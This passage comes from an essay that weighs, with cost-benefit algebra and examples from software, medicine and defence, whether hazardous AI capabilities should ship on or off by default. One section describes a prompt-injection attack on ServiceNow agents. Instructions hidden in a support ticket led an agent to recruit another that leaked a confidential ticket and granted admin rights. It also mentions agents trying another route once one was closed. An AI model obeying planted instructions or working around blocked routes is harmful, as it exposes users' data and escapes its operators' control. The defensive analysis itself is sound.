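Given these results, a security team that chooses its tools carefully over several weeks may hardly notice the default, but an analyst who has to decide during an incident may leave the capability off. This is another reason to settle access beforehand. Turning on a dangerous capability may also require an application and an identity check, which could deter more people than ticking a box would.

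None of these studies concerned hazardous AI capabilities, so a developer should measure the effect directly. It can invite a random selection of eligible users to switch the capability on, then compare them with users who received no invitation. This is safer than switching it on for a random group, which would expose them to accidents. Users who leave the capability off because they have no use for it lose nothing, but if many more of the invited users switch it on and keep using it, inertia was probably keeping others from something they needed.

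### Users who move to another tool

Hugging Face's switch to GLM-5.2 did little harm, as far as the company's account shows. The model read logs on the company's own servers, and the company gained some privacy. The loss is greater if a blocked user gives an unfamiliar agent the password to a live system. Keeping the capability off in the first product then moves the risk of an accident to a tool that may have fewer safeguards.

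Such tools are easy to find. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 openly harmful prompts that any well-designed model should refuse, and gave each one to every model five times. All four Claude models and GPT-5.5 refused every time. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 attempts.

A developer could excuse almost any release by arguing that users will get the capability elsewhere anyway. The estimate should therefore include only the users who would switch to another tool, and only the risk that tool adds. Some users will do the work by hand instead, and a weaker model may be unable to do the dangerous thing at all.

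### Putting a price on each loss

The loss from a refused request is the difference between what the user would have achieved with the capability and what they can achieve with the next best method. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to estimate this loss for security work. It combines how much a request would help a defender with how often legitimate users make it, and also considers how much expertise the answer requires, because an expert can do without the model more easily than a beginner can. The ratings are expert judgements, but they at least stop a developer from treating every refusal as an equal loss.

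Suppose a company has an incident-response team of 20 analysts, whose time costs $100 an hour. Their AI model comes with its ability to analyze live attack code switched off.

| Loss | Assumptions | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests | The model refuses 10% of 6,000 routine requests, and each refusal costs 15 minutes | $15,000 |
| Delay | In each of two serious incidents, the team loses six hours, at $10,000 an hour in further damage | $120,000 |
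| Never switched on | 3.5 fewer analysts use the capability, and each would have saved 40 hours | $14,000 |
| Less safeguarded tool | Three analysts move to another tool, each adding a 1% chance of an accident that costs $500,000 | $15,000 |
| Total | | $164,000 |

The 3.5 analysts come from the default effect. If 90% of the team would have kept the capability on, 18 analysts would have it, compared with about 14.5 when it arrives off. The routine requests exclude those made during the two serious incidents because the second row already counts those refusals.

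Delay makes up nearly three-quarters of the total, although it comes from only two events. A team that counted refusals would see 600 minor annoyances and could easily miss the larger cost. But the delay figure is the least certain. If the team had a serious incident only once in ten years, delay would cost an average of $6,000 a year, and the total would fall to $50,000.

If the team followed Hugging Face's advice and kept a vetted model ready, it might lose half an hour per incident instead of six hours. That would save $110,000 a year, minus the cost of maintaining the model and of any accidents it caused. But the developer can't assume that every customer will do this, and a small company may not have the hardware to run such a model.

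## Choosing between on, off and asking the user

A developer can choose a default with a little algebra, given rough estimates of the accidents a capability would cause and of what users would lose without it. But small changes in some of these estimates can reverse the choice, while others can change a lot without affecting it.

### The rule

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p₁ | Accidents per year if the capability is on by default |
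| p₀ | Accidents per year if it is off by default |
| H | Harm of each accident |
| B | Yearly benefit of the capability when it is on |
| d | Share of that benefit lost when it is off by default |
| s | Yearly cost of running the switch, such as handling requests for access |

If the capability is on by default, its yearly value is

B − p₁ × H

and if it is off by default, its yearly value is

(1 − d) × B − p₀ × H − s

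Off is better when the second amount is larger, which simplifies to

(p₁ − p₀) × H > d × B + s

The left side is the harm that default-off prevents, and the right side is what it costs. Dividing by the number of accidents prevented gives the *break-even harm*, above which off is the cheaper default:

H* = (d × B + s) ÷ (p₁ − p₀)

p₀ is rarely zero, because locks fail and because people who switch the capability on still have accidents. It can even exceed p₁ if enough blocked users move to a more dangerous tool. In that case default-off causes accidents as well as inconvenience, and no level of harm justifies it. The accidents in those other tools belong either in p₀ or in the lost benefit, but not in both. The incident-response team's yearly losses already included them, so its p₀ should leave them out.

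H has to include harm to people outside the company, because a company that counts only its own losses will leave too many capabilities on. Hugging Face, for example, had no part in OpenAI's tests, but its staff had to deal with the break-in.

### An agent with access to the internet

Suppose a company's office agent could have open access to the internet. The figures here are invented. With access on by default, the agent causes 5 accidents a year, such as sending a file to the wrong server, and each costs $20,000. If staff have to request access for each job, there are 0.2 accidents a year. The access is worth $300,000 a year, but staff lose 15% of that when they have to ask for it, and handling the requests costs $10,000.

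Switching the capability off by default prevents 4.8 accidents a year, which would do $96,000 of harm. It costs $55,000 a year, made up of $45,000 in lost benefit and $10,000 for the requests. Off by default is therefore better by $41,000 a year, and it remains better as long as the average accident does more than about $11,500 of harm.

The company can also calculate how much each estimate would have to change, with the others held constant, for "on" to become the better default.

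| Input | Estimate | On becomes better if it |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents a year when on | 5 | falls below 2.95 |
| Accidents a year when off | 0.2 | rises above 2.25 |
| Harm per accident | $20,000 | falls below about $11,500 |
| Yearly benefit | $300,000 | rises above about $573,000 |
| Share of benefit lost | 15% | rises above about 29% |
| Cost of the switch | $10,000 | rises above $51,000 |

The decision would stay the same even if there were ten times as many accidents with the capability off as estimated, so there is little point in refining that estimate. The share of the benefit lost needs a more careful estimate, because the decision would change if it doubled. That could easily happen if approvals are slow or staff give up on asking.

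Several estimates may be wrong at once. If each accident cost $15,000 and staff lost 22% of the benefit, default-off would save $72,000 but cost $76,000, so default-on would be better. With only one of those changes, default-off would still be better.

The company should also estimate the cost of other designs, because a narrow capability that is always on can be better than a broad one with a switch. Suppose the company let the agent reach only approved sites, and this design still led to one accident a year, lost 3% of the benefit and took $5,000 a year to maintain. The total cost would be $34,000 a year, compared with $59,000 for default-off and $100,000 for default-on.

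### A rare accident that costs $10 billion

The same rule applies to a capability that will probably never cause an accident but would do enormous harm if it did. Suppose, again with invented figures, that keeping it off costs users $50 million a year and that an accident would cost $10 billion. Default-off is then worthwhile if it cuts the yearly probability of an accident by more than half a percentage point ($50 million divided by $10 billion). Cutting the probability from 0.8% to 0.2% would save an expected $60 million a year, more than the $50 million cost. But if the probability was only 0.4% with the capability on, even eliminating the risk would save only $40 million a year, less than the cost.

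Showing that the probability is below 0.5% a year would take about 600 accident-free years, by the rule of three. So the developer has to rely largely on expert judgement, and experts will disagree.

The decision can then depend on how the developer combines the experts' answers. Suppose half of the experts put the yearly risk at 0.1% and half at 2%, and that switching the capability off would remove nearly all of it. The developer might take the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 0.45%, and leave the capability on. But if each group is equally likely to be right, the probability of an accident is the ordinary average, 1.05%. The expected loss is then $105 million a year, more than twice the cost of keeping the capability off. The 2% estimate contributes almost all of this loss, as it should, because an accident is twenty times as likely if that estimate is right.

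### Missile defences for airliners

*Should We Protect Commercial Airplanes Against Surface-to-Air Missile Attacks by Terrorists?* (von Winterfeldt and O'Sullivan, 2006) applied this kind of analysis to a real decision. After attacks on civil aircraft in Iraq and Kenya, the American government was considering whether airliners should carry electronic devices that deflect heat-seeking missiles.

They began with open-source estimates. There was a 50% chance that terrorists would attempt an attack within ten years, a missile would hit its target 80% of the time, and a quarter of hits would bring the plane down. A crash would cost the economy $100 billion, mostly because people would stop flying, and even a miss would cost a tenth of that. The devices would halve the chance of an attempt and deflect 80% of the missiles. The devices would cost $10 billion over the ten years, plus $1 billion for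 false alarms.

On these figures, the devices reduced expected attack losses from $18.8 billion to $3.9 billion. Including the cost of the devices, the total was about $15 billion with them and $19 billion without. With the other inputs unchanged, the devices were worth having if the chance of an attempt was above 37%, if a crash would cost the economy more than $74.3 billion, or if they cost less than $13.8 billion.

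Opponents of the devices attacked this result when the researchers presented it, and supporters attacked the case against the devices. The researchers eventually replaced their single best estimate with at least two points of view, shown on a screen with sliders that let officials change each input and see the result. Halving both the chance of an attempt and the economic loss reversed the answer, to $12 billion with the devices and $4.7 billion without.

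People had argued fiercely about whether a plane could survive a hit, but the exercise also showed that the answer hardly affected the decision within the plausible range, while the cost of the devices affected it a lot. The RAND Corporation's estimates implied a cost of $35 billion over ten years, far above the break-even figure. At that price, and with the other inputs unchanged, the devices would not have paid for themselves even if an attack had been certain.

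An AI developer could present its decision in the same way. A security team and a sales team may never agree on the probability of an accident, but they may agree on whether it is above or below 0.5%. In the missile study, von Winterfeldt and O'Sullivan warn that terrorists might switch to weapons the devices can't deflect, which would lower the benefit. An AI agent that finds one route closed may likewise try another, as OpenAI's agents did.

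### When to make people choose

The rule gives the same answer for every customer, but a capability may be worth having for some and not for others. In that case, the developer can set no default and require each customer to choose.

*Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) describes an American company that asked its employees to make an active choice, though only by accident. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join the retirement savings plan. Only 5% ignored the form, even though nothing happened to those who did. The company then moved to a telephone system, and anyone who didn't call stayed out of the plan.

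The researchers compared people hired in the first seven months of 1997, who had to choose whether to enrol, with people hired in the same months of 1998, who did not. Requiring a choice raised initial enrolment by 28 percentage points. Three months after joining, the employees who had to choose were saving at rates that the others took about 30 months to reach. The two groups were similar in age and pay, but the company also switched from paper to telephone and improved the plan, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of requiring a choice. The improvements should have raised enrolment in the second group, which suggests the true effect was at least as large.

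Carroll and colleagues then built a model of when each arrangement is best. In the model, people lose a little every day they stay at a default that doesn't suit them. Switching away from it takes more effort on some days than others, so it makes sense to wait for an easier day. But people who procrastinate wait too long.

If most people want roughly the same thing and don't procrastinate badly, the best default is in the middle of what they want. Requiring a choice is best when people differ widely and tend to put things off. The model also allows for a default at one end of the range, which suits some people and is bad enough for the rest that they change it at once, so a good default doesn't always minimise opt-outs.

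The choice also depends on what users know. Employees seemed to know roughly how much they wanted to save, but many were poor at choosing investments. The researchers therefore suggest that an employer can require employees to choose a savings rate and still set a default for the investments. An AI developer can divide its questions the same way. A customer knows whether its staff test other companies' systems and which servers an agent may touch, so the developer can require answers to those questions. Few customers can judge how sensitive a filter should be, so the developer should set the sensitivity itself.

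Suppose a developer has 1,000 customers. After counting accidents, 300 would gain $40,000 a year each from a capability, and the other 700 would lose $10,000 a year each. Requiring customers to choose between on and off costs $1,000 per customer in staff time.

| Arrangement | Of the 300 who would gain, number with it on | Of the 700 who would lose, number with it on | Net yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
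| On by default | 285 | 420 | $7.2 million |
| Off by default | 216 | 35 | $8.3 million |
| Required choice | 270 | 70 | $9.1 million |

Requiring a choice works best here because it gets the capability to more of those who need it without leaving it on for hundreds who don't. But this result depends on only 10% of the 700 choosing wrongly. If more than about 22% did, off by default would be better.

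Employees who choose the wrong savings rate mostly harm themselves, but a customer who wrongly switches on a hazardous capability may harm other people, a harm the model doesn't include. Requiring a choice therefore suits capabilities whose accidents mostly affect the customer's own systems, such as an agent's ability to delete the company's files. If most of the harm would be to outsiders, the customer has too little reason to choose carefully, and the capability should be off by default.

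### Defaults that make users explain themselves

A developer may have a reason to pick a default that many users dislike. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner made a similar argument about contracts in 1989. They said that when the parties leave out a term, courts should sometimes supply one that a party doesn't want, instead of the one most people would have agreed to. Their reason was that the party who dislikes the term will then have to speak up to change it. They called such a term a *penalty default*.

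Their best-known example is *Hadley v Baxendale*, an English case from 1854. A mill stood idle because a carrier was late with its broken crankshaft, and the court held that the carrier didn't have to pay for losses it could not have foreseen. Millers would prefer full compensation, but this rule gives a miller with a lot at stake a reason to tell the carrier in advance, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

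Switching a capability off by default can show the developer who needs it, which the developer wouldn't learn if it were on for everyone. If exploit-writing is off, a company that tests banks' security has to explain what it does and which systems it will test, and the developer can switch the capability on for those systems only. Customers who don't need it can do nothing and keep the safer version.

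Leaving a capability off by default works only if the people who need it are willing to explain why. A bank may not want to tell a supplier which of its systems are weak, just as a miller may not want to tell a carrier that a shipment is urgent, for fear that the carrier will raise the price. The explanation also has to be true, so the developer needs some way to check it.

The effort of applying also matters. Looking back on this work in the *Yale Law Journal* in 2003, Ayres says that the best rule can depend on subtle differences in what it costs the parties to negotiate. Suppose an application takes a large bank's legal department an hour but a small security firm a week. The default then separates customers by size, and the developer learns little about who needs the capability. A developer can check for this by comparing the customers who start an application with those who finish it.

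### How Microsoft chose its defaults

Microsoft has had to choose defaults for a very large number of users, and it has made mistakes in both directions. *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, by Microsoft security engineer Michael Howard, attributes severe security problems to a flaw in a product that is popular or runs by default. Howard assumed that attackers would find methods nobody had yet thought of. Developers can't fix the flaws those methods will exploit in advance, but they can reduce the number of computers running the flawed code.

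Howard's rule of thumb was that if fewer than 80% of users need a feature, it should ship switched off and be easy to switch on. The rule is quick to apply, because a company can count users more easily than it can estimate accidents. But it accounts only for the inconvenience of switching a feature off, not for the harm the feature could do if left on. It may be reasonable to leave a harmless feature on even if few people use it, and perhaps a very dangerous one should be off by default even if nearly everyone uses it.

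Windows includes protections that make flaws in programs harder to exploit, but text/plain's *Defensive Technology* (2025) explains that most of them were off by default because they might break existing software. Some were on by default for 64-bit programs. These programs were new at the time, so a 64-bit version showed that somebody was still maintaining the program and could fix it. Microsoft used this simple sign to decide which programs got the safer default.

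Microsoft's decision about Office macros shows what can go wrong with asking the user. Macros are small programs inside Office documents, and criminals had long emailed documents containing malicious ones. Office opened these documents with macros disabled but showed a yellow bar with a button to enable them. Criminals only had to write a message that persuaded the reader to click. Readers usually couldn't tell whether a macro was safe, and they were thinking about opening an invoice rather than about security.

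In February 2022 Microsoft announced that Office would block macros in files from the internet and remove the button for enabling them. Users could still unblock a file, but it took several deliberate steps. The change began to reach users in April. Microsoft withdrew it in early July after complaints, then resumed it later that month with clearer instructions. The change disrupted some businesses that depended on macros, but Microsoft evidently decided it could reduce the disruption while still blocking macros by default.

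The security company Proofpoint reported that criminals' use of macros in email attachments fell by about two-thirds between October 2021 and June 2022. This is good evidence that criminals expected the new default to work, but weaker evidence of how much it protected people. Much of the fall came before most users had the new default. Over the same period, criminals also made much more use of other file types, such as disk images and shortcuts, so the number of macro attacks prevented overstates the number of victims spared.

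Microsoft also offers a way to estimate the loss from switching something off before doing so. Its security software for businesses has rules that block risky behaviour by programs, and each rule can run in an audit mode that records what it would have blocked. Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction FAQ* suggests using audit mode for about 30 days, which should reveal the business programs that need an exception.

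An AI developer could trial a new filter in the same way, but a month's trial will probably miss emergencies. If a customer averages two serious incidents a year, there is an 85% chance that none will occur in a given 30 days. The developer should therefore also run records of past incidents through the filter.

The same rules have a warn mode, in which the user can override a block. According to Microsoft's *Attack surface reduction rules overview*, three of the rules don't support warn mode when administrators configure them through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service, but do when administrators use Group Policy, an older tool. A developer who chooses to ask the user has to check whether the question can appear in every configuration and decide what happens where it can't.

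### Agents that recruit one another

ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to handle support requests, left a powerful feature on by default. Its Now Assist agents can find other agents and pass on work they can't do alone. According to AppOmni, a security company, this requires a language model that supports it and agents that are discoverable and on the same team. The default settings meet all three conditions, and customers often don't realise that publishing two agents to the same channel puts them on one team.

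Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, tested what this allowed. He created a user account that could open support tickets but couldn't read other people's, and used it to hide instructions in a ticket. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, the agent recruited a second one that could read and change records. The second agent copied the contents of a confidential ticket into the user's own ticket. This worked because the agents ran with the administrator's permissions. ServiceNow's protection against planted instructions was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights.

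ServiceNow confirmed that the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow AI Agents Can Be Tricked* (2025) quotes Costello as saying that the discovery is alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI". In early 2026, AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* reported that ServiceNow had also emailed customers about the risk, but that the feature was still on by default. Costello thought customers should have to opt in.

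The case for ServiceNow's choice is that much of the product's purpose is to let specialised agents cooperate. Costello told AdExchanger that only a human in the loop would fix the problem, and accepted that this would undercut the automation. If a human in the loop were the only alternative, *d* would be high, and default-on might be right for many customers.

But AppOmni's own account describes cheaper alternatives. A customer can put agents on separate teams so that one that reads tickets can't recruit one that changes records. It can also require approval only for tools that change data or send email, and leave the rest automatic. Either would keep a good part of the benefit. (AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, so it has an interest in the problem, but its advice on settings doesn't depend on buying the product.)

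Costello's tests show that the route exists, but outsiders cannot easily judge how often anyone would take it by accident. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found no published safety evaluations, sandboxing or third-party tests for ServiceNow's agents.

Even so, requiring a choice looks better than the present default. An administrator who publishes an agent is already filling in its settings, so one more question ("Which other agents may this one call on?") would take little effort. The administrator also knows the answer better than ServiceNow does. Emailing customers about the risk helps, but the feature stays on for customers who ignore the email.

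### Expected loss and fixed limits

The rule allows any risk if the benefit is large enough. In the office agent example, if internet access were worth $600,000 a year instead of $300,000, the rule would leave it on despite five accidents a year. If each accident exposed a customer's records, that customer could reasonably object that the company's extra profit did not compensate them.

Many industries set a limit on risk that benefits can't override. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples. Under American aviation rules, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The British nuclear regulator considers a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million.

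Koessler and colleagues argue that setting a limit on risk in advance makes it harder for a company to persuade itself that a risk is acceptable, and more likely that it will act on its own estimates. Their main argument against such limits is that estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. A limit may also give the company a reason to produce an artificially low estimate. They recommend that companies use limits on risk mainly to help decide which model capabilities should trigger extra safeguards, and then act when tests find those capabilities. A limit on risk should be only one factor in the decision.

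Comparing expected losses requires the same estimate of the probability of an accident as setting a limit on that probability, plus estimates of the harm and the benefit. Somebody who wants the capability on can exaggerate the benefit as easily as understate the probability. Unreliable estimates are therefore a weaker argument against a limit than they seem. The main disadvantage of a limit is that it ignores the capability's benefit, so it can block something that would prevent more harm than it causes.

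A developer can combine risk limits with a comparison of expected losses by following the British nuclear example. If the risk is above an upper limit, the capability stays off however useful it is. If the risk is below a lower limit, the capability can be on without further analysis. Between the limits, the developer compares expected losses. The online shop's agent, for example, probably exceeds the shop's limit on accidental database changes unless the staging system has its own password, so the agent should stay off until the shop adds one. After that, if the other routes are as well protected, the shop can consider whether the agent is useful enough to justify the remaining risk.

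The missile study shows that the choice of method can change the decision. The devices cut the chance of a fatal crash over ten years from 10% to 1%. If they had cost $20 billion, a government comparing expected losses would have rejected them, but one that refused to accept more than a 2% chance of a crash would have bought them.

### Waiting when a mistake can't be undone

The developer may know more next year and be able to revisit the choice, which the rule so far doesn't take into account. This possibility favours whichever choice is easier to reverse. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made this point about natural areas in 1974. Because a logged forest can't be restored within anyone's lifetime, it can be right to wait and keep the option of logging later, even if logging now looks slightly better on present information.

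Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case in AI of a decision that can't be undone. A developer can switch off a capability on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that other people have downloaded. To use invented figures, suppose a developer thinks that publishing a model with a hazardous capability intact is equally likely to be safe or to add a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion accident. Withholding the capability would cost users $50 million a year.

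If the developer publishes now, the expected loss is $50 million a year, or $500 million over ten years. Never publishing also costs $500 million, so the rule gives a tie. But suppose that a year of testing would reveal which possibility is true. Waiting costs $50 million in the first year. If the tests show that the model is safe, the developer publishes it and loses nothing more. If they show that it is dangerous, the developer keeps it back at $50 million a year for nine years. The expected total is

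50 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (9 × 50) = $275 million

so waiting is worth $225 million.

If the developer could withdraw the capability at any time, it could switch the capability on now and switch it off after a year if the tests went badly. Waiting would then have no advantage in this example, because the expected loss in the first year is $50 million either way. The gain comes entirely from being able to act on the test results.

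Waiting also helps only if the developer learns something in the meantime. A year without accidents would be weak evidence that the model is safe, since even the dangerous version has a 99% chance of producing one. It would lower the probability that the model is dangerous from 50% to only about 49.7%. The developer has to use the year for something more informative, such as trying to make the model misbehave in a sealed environment, or giving the capability to a few dozen monitored users on its own servers.

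Some accidents cause permanent harm, even if the company can switch the capability off afterwards. It can revoke an agent's access after it leaks medical records, but the records stay public. H then has to include the harm in every later year, so an estimate based only on the cost of the immediate clean-up will be much too low.

Keeping a capability off can also lead to losses that can't be undone. If defenders lack a capability while an intruder is deleting a company's only backups, switching it on the next day won't bring the data back.

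## Setting the threshold for capabilities that must act without asking

An airbag has a few hundredths of a second to inflate after a car starts to crash, which is too little time for the driver to approve it. Comparing expected losses quickly shows that such a device should be on. It is harder to decide how much evidence it should need before it acts and how long it should spend collecting that evidence.

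### Deriving the threshold

Suppose a device picks up signs that it may be needed, and the probability that the need is real is *p*. If the device acts and nobody needed it, it does harm C_false. If it holds back and the need was real, the harm is C_missed. The expected cost of acting is then (1 − p) × C_false, and the expected cost of holding back is p × C_missed. Acting is cheaper when

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_missed)

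The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a missed activation is nine times as harmful as a false one, the device should act whenever the probability that it is needed is above 10%. C_missed includes only the harm that acting would have prevented, which can be much less than the total harm of the event.

Suppose the online shop installs a program that disconnects a server when it detects signs of an intruder. Disconnecting a healthy server costs $5,000 in lost sales, and leaving a real intruder connected costs $95,000 (both figures are invented). The threshold is 5,000 ÷ (5,000 + 95,000), or 5%.

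The program flags 99% of intrusions and 1% of harmless events, but *p* also depends on how common intrusions are. If one event in 1,000 is an intrusion, then 100,000 events include 100 intrusions, and the program flags 99 of them along with 999 harmless events. The probability that a flag is real is 99 ÷ 1,098, or 9%, so the program should disconnect the server. If only one event in 10,000 is an intrusion, the probability falls to about 1%, and the program should leave the server connected.

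The program could also wait for a second check. Suppose the check takes one minute and clears 90% of the false alarms and none of the real ones, but a real intruder does another $10,000 of damage in that minute. When *p* is 9%, disconnecting at once costs an average of $4,550 per alarm, while waiting costs $1,355. When *p* is 50%, disconnecting at once costs $2,500 and waiting costs $5,250. Waiting is worth most when the first evidence is weak.

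C_false is easy to underestimate because false alarms change how people respond to later ones. *Insights for Critical Alarm-Based Warning Systems from a Risk Analysis* (Dillon, Burns and John, 2018) describes a 2012 break-in at the Y-12 nuclear facility in Tennessee, where guards ignored the alarm the intruders set off because the site had hundreds of false alarms every month. On the Deepwater Horizon rig, the gas alarm had been in "inhibited" mode for a year so that false alarms wouldn't wake the crew. If the shop's program keeps disconnecting healthy servers, somebody will probably turn it off, leaving the shop with no protection against real intruders.

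### Defibrillators that waited longer

The best experimental evidence on thresholds comes from implanted defibrillators. These devices monitor the heartbeat and treat dangerously fast rhythms with rapid pacing or an electric shock. They must act without asking, because a patient with the worst of these rhythms loses consciousness within seconds.

The MADIT-RIT trial, published in 2012, randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three settings. All were at risk of a fatal rhythm and had the device as a precaution against a first episode. The table gives the delay before treatment at each heart rate, in beats per minute, and the hazard ratios compared with conventional settings. A hazard ratio of 0.45 means the event happened at 45% of the rate under conventional settings. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

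| Setting | 170–199 | 200–249 | 250 or more | First unneeded treatment | Death from any cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second | 1 | 1 |
| High-rate | No treatment | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 0.21 (0.13–0.34) | 0.45 (0.24–0.85) |
| Delayed | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds | 0.24 (0.15–0.40) | 0.56 (0.30–1.02) |

Both of the stricter settings cut unneeded treatment by more than three-quarters, and patients with the high-rate setting died at less than half the usual rate. Deaths fell by a similar amount with the delayed setting, but the confidence interval just includes no effect.

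One reason a life-saving device saves more lives by acting less often is that doctors had overestimated how often patients needed it. The review *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?* points out that some fast rhythms are far less dangerous than others and may stop without treatment. When a shock ends such a rhythm, that doesn't show that the patient would otherwise have died. An earlier study, PREPARE, also used longer detection times and less aggressive settings. Only 9% of its patients had a shock in the first year, compared with 17% under the usual settings, and they did not faint from abnormal rhythms more often. In the formula, *p* was lower than doctors had assumed.

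C_false may also have been higher than they assumed, because the treatment can do harm. *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, a later analysis of the same patients, found that patients who had an appropriate shock were about six times as likely to die as those who hadn't. Unneeded treatment was also linked to more deaths, but appropriate pacing, which is gentler than a shock, was not. These links don't prove that shocks kill, because the sickest patients probably receive the most shocks. The evidence that the settings affected survival is stronger, because the trial assigned the settings at random.

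The delayed setting was also well designed, waiting a minute at moderately fast rates, where the rhythm was most likely to be harmless, but only 2.5 seconds at the fastest rates, where waiting is most dangerous. A developer could likewise vary the delay with the strength of the evidence.

*Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* describes another randomized trial, ADVANCE III, that supports waiting. The defibrillators in the trial normally acted once 18 out of 24 heartbeats were fast. Requiring 30 out of 40 instead reduced unneeded shocks without causing more fainting.

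The MADIT-RIT result on deaths is less certain than the result on unneeded treatment. Only 71 patients died, and the average follow-up was 1.4 years. Boston Scientific, which makes defibrillators, paid for the trial.

More seriously, a threshold can be too strict. Bruce Wilkoff, a cardiologist whose editorial accompanied the trial, advised doctors to favour "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy", as Stuart reports in *AHA*. He accepted that this would miss some important rhythms. In *Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators*, Thøgersen, Larsen and colleagues (2017) reviewed ten patients whose devices were working normally but did not treat ventricular fibrillation, the deadliest rhythm, in time. Five of them died of it.

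Expert guidance by then recommended a threshold of 185 to 200 beats per minute for every brand, which was higher than the trials had tested for some manufacturers. Thøgersen and colleagues found that this general setting interacted with manufacturer-specific features, such as rules for deciding that an episode had ended. Untreated fibrillation accounted for 11% of all deaths in the period they studied. The ten cases show that a threshold tested on one device may be unsafe on another, and copying a confidence setting from one AI model to the next could carry the same risk. Ten cases can't show that the stricter settings do more harm than good, and the randomized trials suggest the opposite.

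### Airbags that killed children

American airbags in the 1990s had a different problem. They usually inflated in real crashes, as intended, but with enough force to kill someone sitting too close. The federal safety standard had encouraged powerful airbags because it tested them in a 30-mile-an-hour crash with an unbelted dummy the size of an average man.

By November 1997, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated that airbags had saved about 2,620 people, and it had confirmed that they had killed 87 in relatively slow crashes. Airbags had saved about 30 lives for each one they took, so they were clearly worth having on average. But 49 of the 87 were children, many of them unbelted or in rear-facing infant seats, and for young children in the front seat the early passenger airbags probably did more harm than good. A single threshold was wrong for both young children and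 other passengers because C_false was far higher when a child was in the seat.

NHTSA first considered letting garages disconnect airbags at the owner's request. In November 1997 it decided instead to let garages fit on-off switches from January 1998. Owners had to apply and state that they, or someone who used the car, belonged to a group at special risk, such as children who had to ride in front or drivers who could not sit at least ten inches from the steering wheel. Unlike disconnection, a switch lets an adult passenger turn the airbag back on. However, a parent may forget to turn it off for a child, or to turn it back on for the next adult.

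The other remedy was to redesign the airbag. In March 1997 NHTSA changed its test so that manufacturers could quickly introduce less forceful airbags. A 2000 rule required new cars to protect small adults and children too, for example with sensors that keep the airbag from inflating when a child is in the seat. Manufacturers phased in these designs from 2003. NHTSA later estimated that the less forceful airbags alone had cut the risk of death for child passengers in frontal crashes by about 45%, with no clear loss of protection for adults.

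Redesign was the better long-term answer because it didn't depend on anybody remembering a switch, and it reduced C_false, whereas a switch prevented some deaths but allowed others. But redesign did nothing for the millions of cars already on the road, where the only protection available was a switch or a seat in the back. An AI developer that discovers a fault may be in the same position, and could give current customers a switch while it builds a version that doesn't need one.

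### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks incoming aircraft and missiles, classifies them, and can fire with little or no human involvement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members. A Patriot radar later locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired a missile at the radar. On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

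In 2004 the British Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The missile battery's system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence. The Tornado's identification signal was probably not working, and the battery had no direct link to its headquarters.

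The inquiry found that the classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and concluded that they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. In effect, the system was set up as if such a missile were more likely than it was. The inquiry also found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had delayed firing, because its flight path was about to change. As with the defibrillators, a short wait would have supplied the missing evidence. But a crew that delays firing at a real anti-radiation missile may die, so waiting would have made sense only because that threat was so unlikely.

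The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It credited the system with at least eight successes against the nine ballistic missiles it engaged. But coalition aircraft had made 41,000 flights. If a system mistook only one flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so only 18% of its alarms would be real. The board noted that with about 60 Patriot units in the field, even very unlikely errors could be expected to kill somebody.

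The board described the Patriot's operation as largely automatic, with crews trained to trust the software. It said this might suit a heavy missile attack but did not suit Iraq, and it recommended more control by operators. That is sensible, but the Tornado's case shows that putting a person in charge is not enough. The Patriot crew made the final decision to fire, but they had little time and almost no information apart from the wrong classification. An operator adds protection only if they have evidence that the machine lacks, or more time to consider the evidence.

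The F/A-18 case involved a mistake about arming. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the radar had shown a ballistic missile that did not exist. The commander ordered the launchers brought to readiness in case the missile was real. But the system was in automatic mode and launcher readiness was the last condition for firing, so it fired as soon as they were ready. Designers of autonomous systems should check what a system will do when an operator arms it, especially if an alarm is already active.

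### Launching nuclear missiles on a warning

*Launch on warning* means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. In *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, Ford (2010), a former American arms control official, explains that the United States and Russia both keep this option but have not committed to using it. Ford cites an estimate that a president would have about 20 minutes between a briefing and the arrival of Russian land-based missiles. Sending the order and launching the missiles would take up to half of that, which leaves about ten minutes to decide.

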